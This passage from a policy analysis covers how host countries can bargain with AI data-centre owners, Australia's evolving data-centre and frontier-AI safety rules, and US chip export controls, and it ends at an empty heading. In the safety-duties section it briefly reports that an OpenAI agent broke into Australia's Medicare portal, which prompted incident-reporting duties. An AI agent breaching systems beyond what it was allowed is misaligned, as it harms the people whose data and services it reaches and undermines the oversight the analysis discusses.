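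The host's bargaining power also weakens as the chips age. A 100 MW site with new GB200 chips earns nearly $200 million a month at first, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this could fall to tens of millions before the owner replaces them after about four years. If a government makes new demands in the third year, the company can keep using the old chips until they need replacing and install the next generation in another country. It still loses some of what it spent on the building, but it can spend most of the money for the next four years elsewhere, an option a mining company lacks because its ore can't be moved.

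The company with the most to lose may have no control over an AI lab's safeguards. If a landlord owns the building, a cloud company owns the chips and the lab rents them, the lab may have no capital in the country. Threatening the building puts pressure on the landlord, who can't decide how the lab tests its models. A long lease gives the lab something to lose, but a government would do better to make the lab a party to the agreement before construction starts.

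Australia has another chance to bargain during construction. According to Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia*, an investor whose data centre counts as a national security business generally has to start operating within 12 months of foreign-investment approval, or 24 if the Treasurer agrees. A large data centre takes longer than that to build, so investors have to ask for more time or apply again after they have started spending. Mallesons, a law firm that wants Australia to remove barriers to investors, supports longer approvals, which the Treasury is considering. Longer approvals would help investors, but the government would lose a chance to ask them for more.

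It might be wise for Australia to give up the option of changing a deal halfway. A company that expects the government to do this can start with a small site, spread its chips over several countries or demand written guarantees. Australia would then have got more from one project but less from the next.

### The threat to switch off

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host a lot of compute with the oil producers in OPEC. They argue that a country could probably "inflict real costs" if it could credibly take even a single-digit share of the world's compute offline.

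They don't calculate those costs, but their model suggests that the owner would lose a lot of money. Before a site opens, each month of delay costs about $45 million to $60 million per 100 MW, because the owner still receives the income later. Once the chips are running, a month's closure costs nearly $200 million in lost income per 100 MW, and the owner saves little on electricity. Closing a 5 GW campus full of new chips would therefore cost its owner about $10 billion a month. If AI data centres use more than 100 GW worldwide in 2030, that campus would account for less than 5 percent of the total.

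The effect on the world's AI would be smaller. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the rest of the world would replace a lost 5 percent in a little over two weeks. The total would still be lower than without the loss, but the main damage would be to the lab using the campus, especially if it had half its chips there.

Oil producers are also in a much better position than a country that hosts data centres. When OPEC countries cut production, they sell their remaining oil at a higher price and can sell the rest later. A country that switches off someone else's chips earns nothing from the shortage, because the owners of data centres in other countries collect the higher rents. Nobody can sell the lost computing time later. But users can't store AI services as they can oil, so they feel a closure immediately, which helps the host.

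An owner may doubt that the host would carry out its threat. If the host seized the campus to run it for itself, it would need new chips from abroad, and any model it held would fall behind without the company's updates. The company could also ask its own government for help, as the oil companies did in Canada, and Washington controls exports of the replacement chips Australia would need. Australia would also lose tax revenue and probably future investors. Egan hopes that labs in Australia would support the country's intelligence and defence agencies, but those agencies could then be among the first to suffer from a closure.

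A government would find it easier to carry out a smaller threat, such as stopping a lab's work until it passes a safety inspection. Closing a 100 MW site with new chips for one day costs about $6.5 million, more than twice New York's largest fine for a repeated violation. While chips are scarce, the lab can't easily avoid this loss, because moving the work to another site would displace other work there. Companies would be more likely to accept such a power if the law specified when the government could use it and let them challenge its use quickly in court.

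### When hosts compete

A host country can ask for less when another country improves its offer. India has promised foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues say could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible 100 MW site. If India is the company's next-best choice and a site there would open a year later, a new tax break of that size would cancel nearly all of the first country's $543 million advantage. The first country could then ask for very little unless it cut its own taxes.

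Eden and colleagues describe "locational tournaments" in which places, mostly cities and regions, compete for investors. Australian states are competing this way for data centres. New South Wales approved 15 projects in March 2026, and Victoria recently approved one worth A$1 billion in 75 days. Mallesons expects this rivalry to shorten approval times. Britain offers cheaper electricity and faster planning in special zones, while France has prepared twelve sites where developers already have permission to use the land.

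These governments compete on money and speed, and cheap safeguards have little effect on either. Dropping an audit that costs $2 million a year doesn't match a rival's half-billion-dollar tax break. Competition is therefore more likely to make governments cut taxes and speed up reviews than drop incident reporting. But a nervous government may still drop cheap safeguards because it can't tell which of a company's complaints are serious.

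A host country can check some of the warnings that capacity will go elsewhere. Mallesons warns that unless Australia sorts out copyright, capacity will shift to places such as Singapore. But the 5 GW campus that Egan has in mind would need 25 times the capacity that Singapore awarded in its whole August 2026 round. Singapore is a plausible alternative for a small data centre, but not for a campus of that size.

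Hosts can also stop bidding against each other by agreeing on minimum terms. A national law does this for the states within a country. Between countries, the minimum can cost a company no more than it gains by building inside the group rather than at the best site outside. Suppose the United States and every other country in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking except the UAE agreed on a minimum. In their main scenario, a site in the UAE is worth more than an American one, so any extra cost would increase the UAE's advantage. If a short war makes the UAE site worth 1.7 percent less, the group can ask for about $170 million per 100 MW, or $20 million a year. In their long-war scenario, it can ask for about $780 million, or $93 million a year. The group could also ask for more once the UAE ran out of powered sites, because the next-best site outside the group would be worth less.

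Without the United States, which takes most new AI chips, a group of countries could probably agree only on terms that companies hardly notice. Members would also have the least reason to abandon those terms, because secretly waiving a $2 million audit attracts few data centres. Secretly waiving a large tax or a six-month safety review could attract many, so an agreement on such terms needs some way for members to check on each other, such as published permits and tax rulings.

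Members can also make the agreement useful to companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that democracies should recognise each other's safety tests and adopt common rules for outside testing. If ten countries accept the same test, a lab takes one test instead of ten, and a country that leaves the group becomes a less convenient place to build. Companies would also have less reason to worry about setting a precedent, since agreeing to the test in one member country would add no new obligations in the other nine.

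## What host countries have asked for so far

Since March 2026, the Australian government has published several sets of demands on companies that want to build data centres or sell advanced AI. The first dealt almost entirely with energy, water and jobs. Later sets covered AI safety, mostly through duties that might apply to a lab even if it had no chips in Australia.

### The five Expectations

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) sets out five expectations for new and expanded data centres, except small local sites and those that businesses run on their own premises.

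1. **National interest.** Operators should benefit the economy and local communities, protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions, and keep out anyone who has no right to enter the building or its systems.
2. **Energy.** They should bring in new clean generation or storage to offset what they use, pay their share of grid costs, and help the grid cope with peaks.
3. **Water.** They should use efficient cooling and avoid drinking water where possible, pay their share of infrastructure, and report how much they use.
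4. **Jobs.** They should train Australian workers, including apprentices.
5. **Research.** Large providers should offer compute on favourable terms to start-ups, researchers and non-profits, and base engineers and researchers in Australia.

None of the five mentions testing AI models, reporting AI incidents, checking who rents the chips or giving a safety institute access. The day after publication, Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) observed in *Great expectations*, a note from the law firm Clayton Utz, that the focus seemed to be on the infrastructure rather than the AI running on it.

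Two of the expectations could still help with AI safety by accident. Strict control over who enters a building makes it harder to steal a model's weights, and the research expectation could let a safety researcher ask for cheap compute. But a provider could meet that expectation by giving all of the compute to start-ups that build shopping assistants.

### What priority is worth

The government can enforce the Expectations only through the order in which federal regulators handle proposals. Regulators will deal first with the proposals that match the Expectations most closely, and will give no priority to energy-intensive proposals that don't match. A company that ignores the Expectations breaks no law and may still get approval, but it will wait longer.

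The value of priority in federal assessment depends on what is holding a project up. Delay is expensive, so a company that could save six months would willingly pay for many apprentices. But if the project has to wait two more years for a grid connection, a quicker federal assessment would not help. The states and territories also control development approvals, as Mansour and colleagues point out, so the federal government can speed up only part of the process. Some of the Expectations repeat existing law, such as the rule that a data centre pays for its own grid connection, so companies get credit for things they had to do anyway.

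Priority is also relative, so if every applicant promises a solar farm and a training scheme, none of them moves ahead. In its *Submission* to an inquiry into AI and data centres, the Australian Academy of Science asked for measurable reporting, independent checks and clear consequences. It also said that the government should not consider any proposal that fails the Expectations, which would make meeting them a requirement rather than a way to gain priority.

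Even then, the government would lose its leverage once the data centre opened, because it can't take back a fast approval. A company that promised compute for researchers in 2026 could offer very little in 2029. To enforce such a promise, a government needs something it can still withhold later, such as a licence or a yearly tax break.

Ministers have also made agreements with individual companies. In *Speech to the 2nd Annual Australian Data Centres Power & Water Summit*, the industry minister, Ayres, said that Microsoft had signed a memorandum committing it to align with the Expectations, and that Anthropic had committed in another to provide access to compute. He mentioned no penalty for breaking either. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, criticised the voluntary approach in general, telling Information Age in July that "merely aspiration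 and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

Ayres also gave the government's case against refusing data centres. He said the risks multiply if Australia "leans back", but most of the risks he listed are to Australia itself, such as dependence on foreign suppliers. He didn't claim that the chips would go to a less careful country. He also warned that Australians would then have no guarantee of stable energy or secure water, which is odd, because a data centre that Australia refuses would not use Australian electricity or water.

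### From expectations to law

By July the government had decided to make the rules compulsory. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department and standards for large data centres. They expected the standards to become law in early 2027. A consultation paper followed in September. According to Mondaq's summary, data centres below 30 MW would be exempt, and those between 30 and 100 MW would have baseline duties that the government has not yet chosen. The full requirements would apply to data centres above 100 MW and to companies whose sites add up to 150 MW.

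Counting a company's sites together makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a project, as Microsoft did with its three towers in the Netherlands. A developer could still divide a campus among several owners, unless the law also counts together sites that are controlled by the same party.

The largest data centres would have to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all the electricity they use, and each year retire renewable-energy certificates equal to their consumption. They would also have to cut their use at peak times and avoid raising other customers' network charges. Further requirements cover water, training, and consultation with communities and First Nations peoples.

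The government is also considering how to treat projects already under way but not yet operating when the law takes effect. One option is to require their developers to submit compliance plans. The pauses in Singapore and Dublin let approved projects go ahead unchanged, so a rule that covers projects already under way would affect what companies build in the next few years much more than one limited to new applications.

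The same paper raised the possibility of safety and security conditions for labs that train frontier models in Australia, including a duty to tell the authorities about AI incidents. It also asked what information developers should have to give the government. In this first version, the safety duties would have applied only to training in Australia, so a lab could have avoided them by training in Abu Dhabi instead.

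### Safety duties after the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September. On 10 November, ministers announced six duties for frontier AI companies. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" and that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

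Ministers published no draft bill with the announcement. As Piper Alderman points out, they have yet to set penalties or define a frontier AI company, a reportable incident or "rapidly".

The leakage argument depends heavily on which companies have these duties. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes the ministers as saying that the protections will apply to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". If selling to Australians over the internet counts as operating there, a lab has the same duties wherever it trains, and Australia can impose them without hosting any data centres. If only a local office or data centre counts, a lab could avoid these duties by serving Australians from abroad. That would be strange, because the agent that prompted the law was very probably running in another country.

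A parliamentary committee on AI has leaned towards the wider meaning. Its final report, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), made 46 recommendations at the end of November. The committee wants evaluators to work inside the labs with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, and suggests that labs training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

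The committee also wants to protect companies that report incidents. A regulator could not penalise a company using information the company was required to report, though it could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what it finds. A lab that expects a fine for every honest report has good reason to report late or describe the incident as something else. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not promised them.

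### What still depends on hosting

The committee did recommend some terms only for labs that train in Australia. The most important would give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, early access to new models. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, relaying an ABC News report, says the committee advised in October that this be a condition of frontier training. Of the Australian proposals, this comes closest to making permission to train depend on an AI-specific safeguard. For now it is a recommendation, and the November announcement mentions independent evaluation but not early access for the agency.

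It is unclear how much the condition would improve safety. The agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, told the inquiry that the agency already has access to the most advanced models available, through a connection to the United States. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* reports that she wants models hosted in Australia in case that connection fails. Her agency lacks information about incidents and relies largely on the media and voluntary conversations with companies to learn about them. The planned reporting duty would supply that information whether or not the labs train in Australia.

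Early access would be more useful if it let the agency find problems before release, and Bradshaw suggested that her agency could use it to propose safety improvements. Australia could also try to demand early access from every lab that sells there. But Australia is a small market, and a lab that objected could launch its models there later. A training campus would give the government more to bargain with if it asked before construction.

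Australia's defence department wants AI in the country for a different reason. Its chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told the same hearing that the military can't rely on technology based abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". A commercial campus in New South Wales would not remove that risk by itself. An American lab could still withdraw its model from abroad, and the US government could block further chip shipments. The military would need a contract granting it a copy of the model and the right to keep running it. It could run that copy on far fewer chips than a 5 GW training campus holds.

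The committee's recommendation 25 also proposes licensing AI infrastructure to enforce the standards for large data centres. It does not settle who would need a licence, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approval. The government could suspend a licence after the site opens, which it could not do with priority. But the standards the committee describes cover power, water, location and community benefit, not security. Unless parliament adds security, a data centre could keep its licence after letting someone steal a model's weights.

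### What critics want added

Good Ancestors, an Australian AI safety charity, wants the government to use an existing law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. Its December 2025 submission, *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, gives two reasons why the Act may not cover a campus where a lab only trains its own models.

The Act covers a data centre only if it serves governments or other critical infrastructure "wholly or primarily", and a general-purpose model serves everyone. The data must also be critical to a business. That test was written for buildings that store things like bank records, while a training campus may hold little except model weights. The charity Good Ancestors gives the example of a 550 MW campus that OpenAI and the data-centre company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney. NEXTDC advertises it as computing power for government, finance and defence, but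 Good Ancestors thinks the Act would probably not apply.

If the Act did apply, the operator would have to disclose who owns the site, manage its risks and report cyber incidents, and the government could give it orders in a crisis. Good Ancestors imagines a foreign group that rents chips in Sydney and uses them to attack Australian banks. The authorities trace the attack to the building, but the operator barely knows who its customers are, and the government has no power under the Act to make it cut off the customer responsible.

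This is a good argument because only the host can easily give such an order. It also reveals a gap in the November plan, whose duties fall on frontier AI companies. A cloud company that rents out chips but doesn't train models might have no duties under the plan, and an attacker would be unlikely to volunteer for an independent evaluation. But the Act might not identify the attacker either. Good Ancestors suggests that the operator would have to register information about its customers, whereas the Act's register covers who owns or can influence a facility. Australia would probably need a separate rule on customer identification to learn who rents the chips.

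Good Ancestors cites Britain and Singapore as precedents. Britain decides which data centres to cover by their size, while Singapore has since 2024 decided by how many businesses would suffer if a service failed. Neither test requires a data centre's main customer to be a government department or a bank, so both could cover a large AI campus. The charity concedes that data-centre operators can't see or reduce every risk from the models they house, and asks for a second set of duties on developers. The November plan would introduce many of these duties.

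In June 2026, Electronic Frontiers Australia called for a halt to large-scale data centre building until parliament passes binding law (*Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, 2026). In the recommendation itself, it asks only that the federal government make no new deals with global AI companies and stop fast-tracking data centres above 30 MW, with a review after twelve months. Read literally, the recommendation would let a state keep approving these centres at the usual speed.

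The group's proposed safety law would require testing before release and protect whistleblowers. It would also make companies liable for harm from their AI. Courts would presume that the AI caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The November plan includes independent evaluation and a regulator, but not the liability rule or whistleblower protections.

The condition for ending the halt is the weak part. The group wants its whole framework in force first, including a Human Rights Act, privacy reform and a package of labour protections. Purser's criticism of a similar list in Sanders's bill applies here too. If the halt ended once the safety law and its regulator were in place, it could be over in a year or two. A Human Rights Act could take much longer, and companies would plan as if Australia were closed.

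A less noticed proposal in the same submission would require the government to publish the terms of its agreements with AI companies within thirty days. This would help even if Australia refuses no data centres. Australians could check what Microsoft and Anthropic have promised. Other host countries could also see the terms, which would reduce the advantage companies gain from knowing what every government has accepted.

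### What the demands cost

The industry's public reaction to the July announcement was cautious. Belinda Dennett, who heads the trade body Data Centres Australia, told Information Age that "the detail will matter" in whether the laws attract or deter investment. A stronger complaint is that demands drive companies away unless those companies get faster approvals in return.

The government largely accepts this. Albanese said that trying to legislate for every possible risk would create "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether" (quoted in International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026). *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, a note from another law firm, Corrs, describes the planned law as offering streamlined approvals in exchange for meeting conditions on energy and water. *Compensating creators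 while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published in The Strategist, as Egan's argument was, suggests a more explicit exchange. A lab would buy a permit to train in Australia, comply with the Expectations and let rights holders opt out. In return, it would get certainty about copyright and help getting power sooner.

Figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a rough idea of which demands a company would mind. The amounts below are for a 100 MW site.

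| Change | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|
| Opening six months later | Loses $353 million |
| Energy rules that raise the price of electricity by a quarter | Lose about $110 million |
| Security rules, incident reports and an outside evaluation at about $2 million a year | Lose about $17 million over twelve years |
| A levy of 2.5 percent on the site's revenue | Loses up to $60 million a year while the chips are new |

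The Australian Academy of Science proposed the levy to fund public computing, and calls 2.5 percent modest in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*. It is modest as a share of revenue, but if the next-best site would open a year later, a host can ask for at most about $65 million a year. The levy could take nearly all of that in the early years, and could exceed what the host can ask for if the other site would open only six months later.

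The industry's complaint is therefore reasonable about levies and expensive energy rules, but weak about incident reports. It also has some force if approvals don't become faster as promised. The government says the standards will streamline the approval process, which Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) calls fragmented, but the states will keep control of local planning. Victoria proposed its own measures on renewable energy and water in September. They broadly match the federal ones, though a developer may still have to prove the same things twice.

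The Australian government has not helped its own negotiating position. *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, says that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". That may be true, but a lab that reads it will know that the government is unlikely to walk away.

### Offers and demands elsewhere

Other hosts have combined inducements and demands in different ways.

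| Host | What it offers | What it demands | How it enforces the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Expectations | Priority in federal assessments | Clean energy, careful water use, jobs, compute for researchers | Poor matches get no priority |
| Australia, planned standards | Faster and more consistent approvals | Similar terms, with renewable energy to offset all demand | Legal duties, and perhaps a licence |
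| Australia, planned safety duties | Permission to operate | Independent evaluation, security, incident reports | A regulator with penalties |
| Britain | Cheaper electricity and faster planning in AI Growth Zones | Cyber security and incident reports, under a separate bill | Legal duties for data centres above a certain size |
| India | A twenty-year tax holiday | Investment by a foreign operator in an eligible site | No tax break for sites that don't qualify |
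| Singapore | A share of 200 MW | Green power, efficient equipment, local research | Competition between proposals |
| Ireland | A grid connection | Power generation on site | No connection without it |

Only Australia's planned safety duties concern how an AI model behaves. Britain's incident reports cover attacks on the data centre's own systems. Norway already makes operators register and give basic details of their workloads, which is a little closer to asking what the chips are used for.

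India has the most room to add safety terms later. It could make each year's tax relief depend on reporting incidents, and a company with fifteen years of relief left would have a strong reason to comply. A place in the queue for a grid connection is much less useful for enforcement, because it stops mattering once the data centre is connected. Denmark decided in October 2026 to put data centres last in that queue, which protects other electricity users but doesn't reward data centres for being safe. Moving safer data centres up the queue would give companies a reason to accept safety terms while they wait.

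### Why energy, water and jobs come first

Governments start with energy and water partly because voters notice them. A household near a data centre sees its power bill every few months. If a model trained in Sydney helps someone make a weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and Australia has only about 0.3 percent of the world's people. If a government loses an investor by requiring AI safety measures, it bears the whole loss but gets only a small fraction of the safety benefit.

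Conditions on resource use and training are easier to check than conditions on AI safety. A utility can read a meter, and an inspector can count apprentices. Testing a frontier model takes rare expertise, and Australia's AI Safety Institute opened only in 2026. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked in November where the government would find people able to do the evaluations.

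Planning law is also a poor fit for AI safety. The applicant is often a property or cloud company that may not know which lab will rent the building in three years. Although it can commit to using recycled water in 2029, it can't promise that an unknown future tenant will test its models.

The Medicare breach shows that priorities can change once Australians themselves are affected, though its effect is hard to isolate. The consultation paper proposing incident reporting for labs came out in September, the same month the government learned of the breach. By November, ministers were promising a regulator.

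It makes sense to put power and water in the rules for buildings and model testing in the rules for AI companies, so the absence of testing from the March Expectations is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. But some safeguards belong in the rules for buildings because they protect the chips and the weights where they are. These include guarding the weights against people inside the building, knowing who rents the chips, and being able to order an operator to cut off a dangerous customer. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* on the consultation paper also asks for compulsory checks and incident reports whenever risky training of AI agents uses infrastructure in Australia, whoever the developer is. None of these safeguards would require a company to move its chips or wait for power, and the government could still add them before its bill becomes law.

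## Measures that keep refused chips from moving

A country can set terms only for the chips it accepts. If it refuses a data centre, the governments that control the chip supply decide which other countries may have the chips.

The concentration of that supply makes leakage likely, since TSMC can't quickly make more chips. But it also makes leakage possible to block, because a buyer that Nvidia and TSMC are barred from serving has almost nobody else to buy from. By contrast, if Australia stopped selling coal to a country with dirty power stations, that country could buy it from Indonesia or South Africa instead.

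The United States has the most power over chips because American companies design nearly all of the best ones, and under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need American permission even if it never enters the United States. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the factories, memory or chipmaking machines, so together with the United States they could set conditions for almost every buyer outside China.

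Restricting a few countries' chip purchases affects where refused chips go much more than how many reappear elsewhere. In the market formula, *s* would then count only the countries that can still buy freely. With an elasticity of chip supply of 0.2, shutting out countries that have a tenth of the world's chips lowers the small host's leakage rate only from 0.83 to 0.81. The rate would halve only if the countries still free to buy had about a seventh of the world's chips.

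Export rules can lower the risk at the new site much faster. At a leakage rate of 0.83, with a tenth of the reappearing compute going to less careful countries, refusal does harm only if those countries are at least about three times as risky. If export rules cut that share to a fiftieth, the threshold rises to about eleven times.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders's bill would combine a halt at home with a ban on exports. The halt covers the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres, but existing ones could keep running. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so if replacing old chips with better ones doesn't count, companies could keep adding compute in the buildings they already have. The 20 MW minimum applies only to sites that qualify because of their equipment. A smaller site would still be covered if it developed or ran AI models "at scale", which the bill also doesn't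 define. Neighbouring sites under common control count as one, which would prevent the tactic Microsoft used in the Netherlands.

Under its own terms, the moratorium would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that ensure federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with Americans. The laws would also have to prevent later data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. These data centres would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so meeting the other conditions would not be enough. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

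During the halt, the Energy Secretary would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's energy, water, noise, wages and finances. The report wouldn't have to cover how many chips each centre has or which models companies train on them, the facts a safety regulator would most want to know.

The export clause would take effect on the day the bill became law. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban sales of computing equipment for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American halt. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage. It would also apply to shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country.

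Probably no country has comparable laws, since the list includes union labour, a ban on subsidies and approval of AI products. Read literally, the clause would stop nearly all sales of this hardware abroad, including to Australia, Japan and the European Union. American companies couldn't build data centres at home either, so chipmakers would have few places to sell new chips legally and would have to cut production. The leakage rate would be close to zero for as long as the ban held.

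The Commerce Secretary would presumably decide which laws are comparable. A secretary under pressure from Nvidia could accept the EU's AI Act, and the chips could then go to Finland. The bill also defines an AI data centre only for the section on the halt, so lawyers could argue about what the term covers in the export clause. Congress could adopt these measures without any other country's consent, but customs officers abroad would have to help catch smugglers.

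The bill has made little progress. When its sponsors announced it in March 2026, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of Sanders's bill on 24 June, with nine Democratic co-sponsors according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). At the end of August, it was still with the two committees that received it in June. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The calls for a national halt in November may help a new version, but its supporters might leave out the export clause.

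In Asterisk, Purser predicted that companies would move abroad and cited Singapore's pause as an example. But Singapore couldn't control where Nvidia's chips went. She also pointed to the Middle East, where she expected data-centre capacity to grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. That growth is small next to the 100 GW or more that AI data centres worldwide may need by 2030, so the region could replace only a small part of what the United States refused. Her objection is strong against a halt alone, but much weaker if the government also enforces an export ban.

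Purser is more persuasive about the bill's conditions. To buy chips for AI, Japan would have to adopt American labour and environmental priorities, many of which have nothing to do with AI safety. Allies would more easily accept a clause that required only a safety review before release. More countries would then qualify, so more of the refused chips would end up abroad, but in countries with the safeguard that matters most to Sanders's argument about AI risk. Purser favours strong chip export controls if Congress separates them from the rest of the bill.

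### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest any government has come to this is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

The rule divided the world into three groups, listed in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Eighteen allies, including Australia, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, faced limits on how many they could import. BIS also required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more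 than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold California uses.

In October 2024, BIS opened a programme that let data centres it had approved in advance receive shipments without applying for each one. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". The regulation (text on CustomsMobile) required operators to have a credible plan or a good record on physical security, cyber security and staff vetting. They also had to respect human rights, comply with export law and have no ties to the military and intelligence users that US rules restrict.

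If Australia had refused a data centre under this rule, the company could have moved its chips freely to Japan or Norway but would have faced limits on moving them to the Gulf or Malaysia. The rule would therefore have changed the leakage rate very little, but it would have reduced the share of refused chips that went to less careful places. The security conditions would also have made theft harder at the approved sites, though they didn't require anyone to test models.

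Companies that sell the chips criticised the rule. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Foreign governments complained too, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, so there is no record of how many chips it would have redirected. The reversal shows that when controls depend on one government, the next administration can drop them.

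### American export rules in late 2026

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and introduced narrower controls. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, and BIS added five more, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

| Destination | Is a licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, Canada and most other US allies | Generally not |
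| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for companies with US headquarters, whose shipments need monthly reports |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for government agencies and companies on an approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |

Companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country need a licence to obtain the chips in any country. A separate rule, covered below, applies to data centres that rent computing power to such companies, wherever the data centres are located.

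BIS chose the five new countries because it thought chips sent there had "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the rule as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The outcome closest to Egan's fear is that Australia refuses a site and a Malaysian cloud company gets the chips. That company now needs a licence, but Microsoft doesn't, so Microsoft could still move its chips from Sydney to Johor. The new rule does little to reduce leakage, but it makes an American operator more likely to control the chips that end up abroad.

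Other governments didn't have to agree to any of this. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, such as smuggling, false paperwork or companies that hide their real owners. It could respond by restricting imports from those countries or blacklisting companies. The rules reduce only one kind of risk, because BIS designed them mainly to stop China from using American chips. A careless lab from an allied country can buy as many chips as it likes without promising to test its models or report incidents.

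### Terms for the Gulf

In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, each company's full allowance would fill one data centre of 70 to 105 MW.

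Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not specify. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) recommended that the government make them public. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the chips in Abu Dhabi are better or worse protected than they would have been in Sydney.

The United States relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and approved companies can buy advanced chips without a licence. The companies that qualify include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). G42 and Core42, which are Emirati, will have to apply to stay on the list of approved companies if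 they don't become American companies by 6 April 2027.

An American company on the list that loses a site in Australia can therefore send the chips to Abu Dhabi more easily than before. The July rule also makes it less likely that American licence conditions would make safeguards stricter there, since approved buyers no longer need licences. BIS does consider a company's record before approving it, and has an export control officer in the country. But its stated reasons for the change include Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and don't include how Emirati AI companies test their models.

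### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets a common standard. It would judge the country rather than each company, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also ban the sale of AI chips to those countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

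The export ban would resemble the one in Sanders's bill, except that the buyers would have helped write the standard. The import ban would make an uncertified country a less profitable place to build. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 percent, so losing 5 percent should lower it by about as much. That drop is more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States in site value. If the UAE stayed uncertified, a data centre there would lose its advantage once the ban cut its revenue by about 2 percent.

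An agreement to keep refused chips from moving would work only if the main chip-producing countries and several large markets joined. The United States would be hard to replace, since it has the most power over chips and is home to many of the customers. A lower standard would attract more members but protect people less.

Import bans work better on goods than on models. A lab could train a model in an uncertified country, copy the weights to a certified one and claim to have trained it there, so inspectors would need records of which chips trained the model. A government could also exempt a project from the scheme by calling it military. And a lab that uses a model only for its own research has no exports to ban.

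Certification might leave the leakage rate high. If Australia refused a data centre, the chips could still go to Canada or Japan, where the same minimum safeguards would apply. Refusal would then have little effect on AI risk either way. The ban on sales to non-members would leave chips unused only if many members were short of powered sites.

### Identifying large customers

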